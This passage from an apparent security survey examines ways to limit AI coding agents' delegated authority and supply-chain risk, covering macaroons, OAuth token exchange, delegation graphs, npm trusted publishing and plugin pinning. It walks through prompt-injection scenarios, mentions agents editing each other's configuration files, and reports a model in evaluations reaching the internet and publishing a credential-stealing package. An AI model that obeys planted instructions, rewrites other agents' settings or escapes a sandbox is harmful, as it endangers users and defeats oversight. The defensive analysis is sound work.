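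Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the key K, and anyone with K could create a macaroon with any caveats they liked. A task that involves a code host, a package registry and a cloud provider therefore needs a separate macaroon for each. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this but requires more computation.

The cryptography is the best-established part of macaroons. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) analyzes it formally, and Birgisson and colleagues built and measured a prototype. Adoption is harder, and Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. He also shows how they can work with ordinary OAuth tokens, with limits such as scope and expiry written as caveats.

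The main objection to narrow tokens for coding agents is that they do not stop an agent from using other credentials on the machine. On a laptop, the installed agent could read the first agent's macaroon, or the developer's, if either is in a file it can open. It would then have the wider authority without breaking any cryptography. This applies to every proposal based on issuing narrower credentials, so each also needs a sandbox, a separate account or some other barrier between the agents.

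*Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines limits on the running agent with optional hardware monitoring of its identity, authority and access. This is a product announcement and does not test how well the combination works.

### Recording who acts for whom

In the OAuth standard, a separate authorisation server issues the tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) specifies how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next step of a task. In the specification's example, a service receives a user's token, exchanges it for one that lasts one minute, and uses the new token to call a second service.

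Jones distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates Alice, its token identifies only Alice to the service that receives it. If Alice delegates to the agent, the token can identify both of them, with Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. When that agent delegates to a second agent, the server that issues the token can list the second agent as the current actor and nest the first inside that entry as an earlier actor. Longer chains add more levels of nesting, with the oldest actor innermost.

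A service that receives such a token must base its access decision only on the token's main fields, such as its subject and scope, and on the current actor. Jones calls the earlier actors "informational only". This rule is sensible because an actor's entry contains its identity but no scope or expiry time, so the service could tell that an agent had been in the chain but not what that agent had been allowed to do. To judge earlier actors, the service would also need a policy for every agent that might appear in a chain. The authorisation server can judge them better because it sees the old token when it issues the new one.

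But the standard does not require the server to narrow a token's scopes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that a program can request and receive a token with wider scopes than an intermediary in the chain had. Whether this happens depends on the server's policy. The nested record can help an investigator later identify which agents took part, but it does not limit any of them.

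A token can include a field that lists who may act for its subject, which helps the server decide whether to allow an exchange. For example, Alice's token could allow exchanges only by her usual coding agent. Jones also warns that if the server does not authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

Scopes in these requests can be broader than they look. A program that requests *read* and *write* at both a document store and a code host is requesting all four combinations of permission and service. An agent that only needs to read documents and write code should therefore request two tokens, because a single token may also let it change the documents.

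The OAuth token exchange standard, published in January 2020, was not written for chains of agents. Engineers have since proposed additions in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit and that have no official standing. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating a delegation path over several exchanges. It defines six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain is visible to a service and whether the service can verify that part. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for recording actors in several kinds of OAuth token, with a label for each actor's entity type. Both proposals aim to improve the record of delegation, but a server would still need its own rule for narrowing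 authority.

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth with a token specifically for delegation from a person to an agent, so that companies could keep their existing login systems. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes this proposal and argues that any token-based approach is limited, because a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it and cannot reflect anything that changes while the agent is working.

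### Checking the chain at every request

Ibrahim and Li, who work at a Huawei research centre, would keep the delegations in a central graph and consult it each time an agent tries to do something. A company's existing permissions for people stay as they are. For a given permission on a given resource, let P be the people who already have it. Let S be the agents with an active session in the part of the organisation the resource belongs to, and C the agents that someone in P has authorised, directly or through other agents. The permission then belongs to

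P ∪ (S ∩ C).

Under one proposal, an agent needs both an active session in the right place and an unbroken chain of valid delegations from a person who has the relevant permission. Each delegation can have conditions, such as an expiry time.

In one example, a developer, Alice, delegates a task to a planning agent, whose authority expires at the end of the day. The planning agent authorises DocReader to read the project's documents and Copilot, a coding agent, to write to the repository. One document contains a planted instruction to push the repository's contents to production. DocReader may try to follow it, but the system refuses the attempt because DocReader has permission only to read documents. Copilot could push code, but it hasn't read the document that contains the instruction.

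The planted text can still cause the push through the planning agent. DocReader reports back to the planning agent, and its report may repeat the instruction or present the push as part of the task. If the planning agent accepts this and asks Copilot to make the change, every check passes, because Copilot has a chain of delegations leading back to Alice. The separation makes the attack harder because it must mislead a second agent. But the planning agent can still instruct Copilot, and that ability counts towards its effective authority.

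Ibrahim and Li prove that any agent with access has a session in the right scope and a valid chain from a person who has that access. This limits an agent to what the person may do, which is weaker than attenuation. Suppose Alice may read the web and finance departments' files, but the planning agent has a session only in the web department's scope. If DocReader got a session in finance, it could read files that the planning agent cannot, and the proof's conditions would still hold. Their published rules also don't tie a delegation to a particular permission, so DocReader is restricted to reading only if someone attaches that condition to the delegation. They leave the rules for comparing scopes to whoever writes the policy.

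Ibrahim and Li tested the prototype in OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation engine, with synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The median check took under 7 milliseconds in all 13 scenarios. In the largest, which had about 786,000 relations, adding agents raised the median check time by only 30% but made the mean 2.2 times as long, so a minority of checks must have become much slower. The tests measured speed, using randomly chosen requests rather than requests made by a language model.

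### Only what every member of the chain may do

Tallam's architecture also takes the whole chain into account, with a stricter rule. Each member *i* of the chain has a recorded set of rights Kᵢ. The agent at the end may use only the rights that appear, unexpired, in all of these sets:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

If every agent in the chain received a subset of its creator's rights, K* is normally just the last agent's set, and the intersection adds little. The intersection matters more when an agent asks for help from another that already has its own rights. In the earlier example, Planner had *read-repo*, *edit-repo* and *run-tests*, while Release had *read-repo* and *publish-package*. If Planner asks Release to publish something, the request fails because only *read-repo* is in both sets, whereas attenuation alone would not have stopped it.

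The protection works only if the system identifies Planner as the source of the request. When Planner edits a file that Release later reads, the recorded chain may go directly from the maintainers to Release, omitting Planner. Tallam has each delegator sign its step so that changes to the chain can be detected, but signatures cannot reveal influence that was never recorded as a delegation.

The intersection also stops some authority from outlasting its source. Suppose a developer gives an agent the right to publish for 60 minutes. After 50 minutes, the agent passes the right to a second agent for 30 minutes, which Tallam's rules allow because 30 is less than 60. The second agent's grant would last until minute 80, but the first agent's right expires at minute 60. The intersection then no longer includes the right to publish, so the second agent loses it too.

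A rule this strict also blocks legitimate work. At Tymshare, it would have protected the billing file, because the customer had no right to write in its directory. But it would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics there, unless the compiler could write them on its own behalf, outside the customer's chain. The same problem arises whenever a specialised agent is supposed to do something that the requester is not allowed to do.

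Tallam built the part that makes decisions and reports that it narrowed authority correctly in every trial, taking a few microseconds per decision. The wider architecture is a design, and Tallam argues for its security properties without formally proving them. Tallam has not tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

### Permission to grant permissions

An agent can be competent at its own task and still be a poor judge of which other agents deserve trust. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose meta-permissions, which determine what rights an agent may grant to others. An agent could have permission to push code, for example, but not to let another agent push code. If it still needed to delegate the task, an outside verifier would first have to review and approve the transfer.

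Macaroons offer no such control by themselves, because anyone who has one can copy it or derive a narrower one. The OAuth field that lists permitted actors comes closer, because the server can refuse an exchange by an agent that is not on the list. Ibrahim and Li also describe how a company could use their model to limit how many times an agent may pass a delegation on, or to require approval from several people before one takes effect, but they leave these limits out of the core system.

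The idea suits installer agents because it addresses both the decision to create another agent and the rights that agent gets. It can't work if the installer can pass on its credentials by copying a file, or if the new agent inherits them with its environment. Tomašev and colleagues present a conceptual framework, with no implementation or measurements of the rule.

### Taking authority back from running agents

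A user may also want to withdraw authority later, after noticing a mistake or an attack, and by then the agent may have delegated part of it several times. The proposals differ a good deal in what happens next:

| Proposal | What ends the authority of an agent that is already running |
| --- | --- |
| Macaroons | An expiry time, a revocation list at the service, or a caveat that requires a fresh proof from elsewhere |
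| Token exchange | Expiry of the agent's own token, unless the server has been built to pass on revocations |
| Ibrahim and Li | Removal of a necessary delegation or session from the graph, from the next check onwards |
| Tallam | Expiry of the right anywhere in the chain, or an order that narrows the chain while the agent works |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Automatic cancellation of tokens along the chain after suspicious behaviour or a sudden loss of reputation |

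Token exchange has the clearest gap. Jones specifies that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first does not generally revoke the second. If the server gives each new token a full lifetime, an agent could keep its access long after the user revoked the original by exchanging each token shortly before it expires. Short lifetimes help only if the server also checks that the original authorization is still valid.

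Tallam forbids delegations without an expiry time, so an agent with a long task needs regular renewals. Until the next renewal, a delegation chain keeps the rights each member had when it delegated, even if a member has since lost some of them. If, ten minutes into a one-hour delegation, a company removes a developer's right to publish, the agent can keep publishing for the remaining 50 minutes unless somebody also orders the system to narrow the chain.

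Ibrahim and Li's graph handles this better because once Alice's delegation to the planning agent ends, DocReader and Copilot also fail their next checks, unless another valid chain leads to them. This applies only to actions that go through the checks. An agent with a shell can still change local files, and a service that accepts an ordinary token without checking the graph will keep accepting it.

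Revocation also can't reverse what an agent has already done. Tallam includes a way to roll back actions, but acknowledges that nobody can unsend an email, and proposes requiring explicit authorisation before irreversible actions. Publishing a package is one such action, because people may install it before anyone withdraws it.

### From a request to a set of rights

All of these systems need someone to decide what the new agent should be allowed to do. A developer who asks an agent to fix the failing tests has not said whether it may install a package, change the build settings or start a subagent. Ibrahim and Li point out that agents can come up with actions that no list of scopes anticipated. They propose limiting an agent to certain resources, such as one project's folder, instead of listing every action it may take.

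Resource limits are easier to write, but access to some resources gives an agent more power than is obvious. Permission to edit a repository can include permission to edit its CI workflow, which the Gheist attackers used to reach stored secrets. Tomašev and colleagues propose narrower permissions that specify which operations an agent may perform on particular data. These could exclude the workflow file, but only if the person writing them knows that editing it can expose secrets.

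Potti's Intent-Based Access Control, which Ibrahim and Li also describe, uses a language model to translate the user's prompt into permissions. OpenFGA, an ordinary program, then stores and enforces them. The user doesn't have to write rules, and a later prompt injection into the working agent would not change the permissions by itself. But if the model misinterprets the request, OpenFGA will enforce the wrong permissions.

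An agent can also do harm by combining rights that are each reasonable. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential files and post public comments can leak a secret. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorising agents and found that the two main unsolved problems are limiting such combinations and enforcement while agents run. Tallam's design can forbid an agent from sending anything outside the company after it has read confidential material. In a chain of agents, one might read the file and another might post the comment, so the system would need to track what passes between them.

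Tighter limits reduce these risks but make an agent more likely to fail at a legitimate task. A subagent that may edit only the tests cannot fix a bug in the code they test. It can ask for more rights, but frequent requests interrupt the user, who may start approving them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine, reversible work and temporary permissions, sometimes with human approval, for riskier tasks.

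How much such limits would reduce the work agents get done is still a guess. Ibrahim and Li measured the speed of their checks, and Tallam's tests did not use live agents. Tallam proposes measuring safety and usefulness together with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle realistic email, banking and travel tasks while attackers try to inject instructions.

### NIST's work on agent identity

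The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could help by settling on common methods. It launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's first paper on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identifying information should last only for one task, whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. In the accompanying notice, NIST (2026) also requested comments on auditing and on controls against prompt injection.

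The agency followed this with two blog posts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) discussed design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The posts and the concept paper are not standards, so vendors cannot claim to comply with them.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The responses have shaped a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to demonstrate how organisations can identify, authenticate and authorise agents. The notice still described the project as planned.

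## Proposals for limiting what an agent may install or configure

Narrowing a new agent's token limits what the agent can do with it, but doesn't determine whether the agent should be on the machine or who can change its settings later. Most measures that address those two questions are ordinary security practice, and each takes time, reduces convenience or removes features. Several also rely on software to check what it downloads or who is publishing it, and in 2026 researchers found that two widely used checks of this kind were incomplete.

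### Settings that no agent can write

Agents now often refuse to loosen their own settings, but Kaplan thinks blocking them from writing to configuration files would be more durable. The block has to cover every agent's files, because Claude Code and Codex each guarded their own and edited the other's. The security company Bloom found that a developer's machine can have five or more agents (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). If each agent's harness keeps its own list, somebody has to maintain 25 entries for five agents, one for each pairing of an agent with a set of files. If the operating system or a shared sandbox makes the files read-only for all agents, five rules are enough. A sixth agent would add eleven entries to the separate lists, but only one shared rule.

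The ban also has to cover CI workflows and instruction files, like the one through which Planner could direct Release. Under a strict ban, developers would have to write instruction files, create subagents and repair workflows by hand, all tasks they now ask agents to do. Kaplan's compromise is a sandbox that blocks these writes unless the user approves them. The approval prompt comes from outside the model, so planted text that manipulates the model can't keep the prompt from appearing.

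Limits on agents don't apply to other programs. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm added its hooks without going through an agent, and preventing that would require settings files that the developer's own account can't change.

### Approval before something is added

A harness can require a person's approval before adding a package, a plugin or an MCP server. Text planted to manipulate the agent may then get it to request an installation, but the installation won't go ahead unless the person approves it.

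Users often can't see what they are approving when they install a plugin. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin's skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server, and that the user agreed to none of these individually. In the setup Red Hat describes, every part of the plugin also has all of the user's permissions, and anyone who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever code is in the repository at that time.

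People may also approve an installation because the agent recommended it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises an intrusion at a software company, which the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active session with a coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. Once the package was on the machine, the attacker stole credentials and released a worm that spread to about 100 internal repositories. An approval prompt would have helped only if the person had checked the package outside that conversation.

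Trent recommends sending installations through a company's own package server or a list of allowed packages. One reviewer can then check a package for everybody, though developers have to wait for anything not yet on the list. Waiting before adopting a new release can also protect users. Trent (2026) reports in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now has a cooldown for this purpose. StepSecurity flagged the unauthorised Cline release after 14 minutes, so even a one-day delay gives scanners plenty of time, but it also holds back urgent security fixes by a day.

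### Install scripts off by default

npm used to run a dependency's install scripts automatically. Version 12, released on 8 July 2026, runs them only if the project has approved the package, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. A compromised package can still reach the machine, but it can't run a command merely because someone installed it.

In February, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that dependencies fetched from Git could run code during installation even when the user had disabled scripts. npm 12 blocks Git dependencies by default too, along with those from other web addresses. It also blocks automatic compilation of native code, which can run commands even if a package declares no install script.

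npm packages that need compiling stop working until somebody approves their install scripts. npm records the approvals in an ordinary project file, which a coding agent can usually edit, so a team should review changes to the approvals as carefully as changes to an agent's permissions. Globally installed programs, which include many coding agents, have a separate setting. The rest of a package's code still runs when a developer or a test first uses it.

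### Separate places for agents, and a list of them

Separate accounts or containers keep agents from reading each other's files and tokens. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Tester would not have found the cloud key if it had run in a container without the developer's home directory.

Each container needs its own tools and some credentials. If the developer copies every saved key into each one, the separation achieves little, and Trent advises keeping long-lived tokens out of the containers altogether. Agents that work on the same project usually share its folder, so they can all access any configuration there unless something else protects it.

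The boundary also has to contain the agent. Trent describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which models in cybersecurity evaluations reached the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, while apparently believing it was still in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

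Malware scanners may not detect an unwanted agent after it is installed, because it can be genuine software, as the OpenClaw that arrived with Cline was. A program can detect such an agent only by comparing what is installed with a list of what should be. The list also needs to cover hooks, MCP servers, background services and the credentials given to each agent. Trent notes that a changed configuration can survive the removal of the package that changed it. Maintaining the list requires monitoring developers' machines and updating the list whenever someone tries a new tool, and the list helps only after the unwanted agent has arrived.

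### Splitting up the CI pipeline

For Cline's pipeline, Khan recommended letting the triage agent read files and make the few GitHub requests it needed, but not run shell commands or edit files. An agent compromised by prompt injection could then still post a misleading comment, but it could not run a program. The restriction would also prevent the agent from reproducing a reported bug by running the code.

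He also advised against using a cache in any job that has publishing credentials, because an untampered release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time. Cline removed the cache from those jobs on 9 February. The attacker's use of the cache at Cline is inferred from failed jobs, but a later case is well documented. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, describes how attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. A job that ran code from an outsider's pull request altered the shared cache, the release job used the altered files, and the attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages. Separating the caches would have prevented this attack, but taking tools away from agents would not have, because no agent was involved.

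Khan's remaining recommendation was to publish nightly versions as a separate package under a separate publisher, with credentials that work only there. Someone who stole those credentials could then release a malicious nightly version but not a production one. However, the maintainers would have to manage a second publisher identity, and people who test nightly versions would have to install a different package.

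A project can also require a person to approve each release, which is practical for a monthly release but much less so for one that goes out every night at 2 a.m. Where the approval takes place matters, because a direct upload to the registry bypassed the step in Cline's pipeline. Attackers also target the people who approve releases, and an approval from a compromised laptop may offer very little protection. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign that tried to get maintainers of some of the most heavily used Node.js packages to install fake "review software".

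### Trusted publishing and the abandoned names

Trusted publishing starts with a setting on npm, where the package's maintainer names a GitHub repository and one of its workflow files as the permitted publisher. Each run of the workflow gets a signed identity token from GitHub and trades it with npm for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, as Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. A thief who copies the credential has very little time to use it.

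Trusted publishing protects a package only if its maintainers also turn off publishing with ordinary tokens, which Cline apparently had not done. Until recently, even careful maintainers had a reason to keep a token, because trusted publishing did not cover changes to an npm package's tags, which determine, for example, which version people get when they ask for the latest. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) announced on 30 September that trusted publishing can now cover these changes, through a permission that is off by default. Maintainers can also let a pipeline stage a new version without letting it publish directly, so that a person can take the last step.

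Bloom found a flaw in how npm recognised the trusted repository. GitHub gives every repository a permanent ID and includes it in the identity token, but npm checked only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could claim the old name without stealing anything, and npm would accept them as the publisher. Bloom confirmed this on its own packages and repositories.

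According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw affected only packages that the named repository had not yet published. Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages whose repository name was free to claim. Most were not widely used. Zorz's figures work out to several hundred downloads a month for each, but a single hijacked package can be enough for an attack if the right developer installs it. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

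GitHub announced its fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. A new configuration now expires unless the repository publishes the package within 48 hours, and the first publication ties the configuration to the permanent ID. npm also now refuses trusted publishing from jobs started by an issue comment. Zorz points out that GitHub did not say whether older configurations already used for publishing were also tied to the ID.

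### Plugin4Shell

Plugin marketplaces rely on a similar promise. After a reviewer examines one version of a plugin, the marketplace pins the plugin to that version's commit hash, a 40-character identifier for an exact snapshot of the code. Users should then get the reviewed version even if the author later changes the plugin.

On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked which version they had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so this could happen without any action by the user.

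The repair is small. After the download, the agent compares what is actually in the folder with the pin and stops if they differ. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the state of the four products on 21 September:

| Agent | State |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

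AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent installs the plugins. A marketplace could accept only plugins from code hosts that block one form of the attack, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI. AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says was unaffected. It also calls the flaw "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", which is hard to accept because AIR describes in the same post its earlier work on 925 skills hijacked through their repositories. Its claim that a check was missing is more credible, since two of the vendors released fixes.

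Even a correct pin guarantees only that users get the version the reviewer saw. If the reviewer missed a problem, every user gets that problem too. Each update also needs a new review.

### What build provenance can prove

Build provenance reveals when an impostor publishes from outside the real pipeline, but if an attacker gets inside that pipeline, the record is accurate even though the attacker controlled the build.

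Three cases from 2026 show how a valid record can accompany a release that nobody should trust:

| Case | What the record accurately showed | What was wrong | A check that could have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TanStack, May | The right repository, workflow and main branch | Altered files from the cache ran inside the release job | An alert when a failed job publishes a package |
| Red Hat, June | A temporary branch of the right repository | An attacker with a maintainer's account had added a false release workflow | Accepting releases only from the protected branch |
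| Bloom's own test | A repository under the trusted name | The name had a new owner | Comparing the repository's permanent ID |

In the TanStack case, a user who checked that the record named the expected repository and workflow would have found nothing wrong. SLSA notes that both jobs behind the malicious releases failed because a test caught a problem, but the attackers had already published with the job's credential. Ordinary tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the job succeeded.

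*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that in the Red Hat case, npm trusted a workflow's file name on any branch, so protecting the main branch made no difference. More than 30 packages carried the Miasma worm. The record named the temporary branch, but nobody was checking it. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert reports in *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* that many maintainers leave blank the field that would have stopped this kind of attack, and that filling it in takes about five minutes per package. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

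The SLSA project proposes stricter build systems. It rates npm's provenance at its Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't alter another's cache and that a build can't reach the signing credentials. The project says Level 3 would have prevented the cache tampering at TanStack, which is plausible because Level 3 forbids such tampering. Level 3 would not have fixed the job that ran outsiders' code, and it doesn't show whether the source code is harmless. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

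Independent parties can also rebuild a package from its source and compare their copy with the published one. If a poisoned cache in the original pipeline had altered the published copy, the two would differ. This works only for software that builds identically every time, and somebody has to pay for the second build. The comparison would not detect malicious source code, because both builds would contain it.

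### Which change would have stopped the Cline attack?

Changes to the triage job or the cache would have stopped the attack only if the attacker took Khan's route, which nobody has proved. Changes at the token step or later would have stopped it whichever route the attacker took.

| Single change | Link | Would it have kept OpenClaw off users' machines? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shell or editing for the triage agent | Triage agent | Yes, on Khan's route |
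| No cache in jobs with publishing credentials | Shared cache | Yes, on Khan's route, even with the triage agent under an attacker's control |
| A separate nightly package with its own token | Publish token | Yes for users of the production package, if the token came from the nightly job |
| Trusted publishing, with ordinary tokens turned off | Publish token | Yes, because the old token would not have worked on 17 February |
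| Human approval in Cline's pipeline | Publish token | No. Cline had this for production releases, and the token bypassed it |
| Human approval at the registry | Publish token | Yes, if the approver had noticed that the release was not Cline's |
| Install scripts off | Cline package | Yes, for this version |
| Approval before each installation | Cline package | Probably not, because users had chosen to install Cline |
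| Read-only agent configuration | None | No. The release changed no agent's settings |
| A container for Cline | Developer's machine | No, but OpenClaw would have stayed inside the container |
| An inventory of agents | Developer's machine | No, but it would have helped owners find and remove OpenClaw |

Turning off ordinary tokens looks like the best single change. It would have taken little work, because Cline had already set up trusted publishing, and it would have made the mistaken revocation harmless. But an attacker whose code ran inside the nightly job could still have published during the run, as happened at TanStack. They would have had to do so before 9 February, when Cline removed the cache from its publishing jobs, and they could not have kept a credential for later.

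Disabling install scripts is less dependable than the table suggests. Anyone with the token could have changed Cline's program instead, and the change would have taken effect the next time a developer started it. npm 12 disables these scripts by default, but that default arrived five months too late to help. In the triage job, it would have blocked the kind of package that Khan used in his tests, but an agent with a shell could have run something else.

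*Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats*, a guide for Socket (Zanki, 2026), covers release approvals, revocation and trusted publishing. The attack on Cline supports treating these as separate protections, because Cline's pipeline had two of them and the attacker still needed only the old token.

### Approvals that become automatic

Monperrus (2026) observes in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that agents are productive because they can install dependencies, run tests and apply patches without a person stepping in each time. On this view, an approval prompt before every installation removes much of the reason for having an agent, and people who see the same prompt all day stop reading it.

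How bad this gets depends on the number of prompts. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Over 22 working days, 350 packages would mean about 16 prompts a day. But Adebayo reports in the same article that developers' machines see only two or three direct installations a day. People may tolerate that many prompts, but sixteen a day would probably train them to click yes. Bloom sells protection against such installations, and its counts don't show how many a developer would have refused.

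It therefore makes sense to require approval only for rarer and more consequential events, such as a new agent, plugin or MCP server, a change to another agent's settings, or a public release. Packages that a project already declares could install without a prompt, with their scripts disabled. A cooldown or a company's package server would then have to guard against one of those packages turning malicious.

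The objection that isolation makes an agent less useful is harder to answer. An agent in a container with no credentials and no network can edit code and run some of the tests, but it can't install a missing library, push its work or investigate a fault in a live service. Each exception that restores one of these abilities also gives an attacker something to reach. A developer can limit the damage by giving the agent one narrow credential for one repository, but an agent that has to fix a production database needs access to that database. The measures in CI mostly avoid both objections. A release job without a shared cache runs a few minutes longer but doesn't require anyone's approval, and an agent that only labels issues can do its job without a shell.
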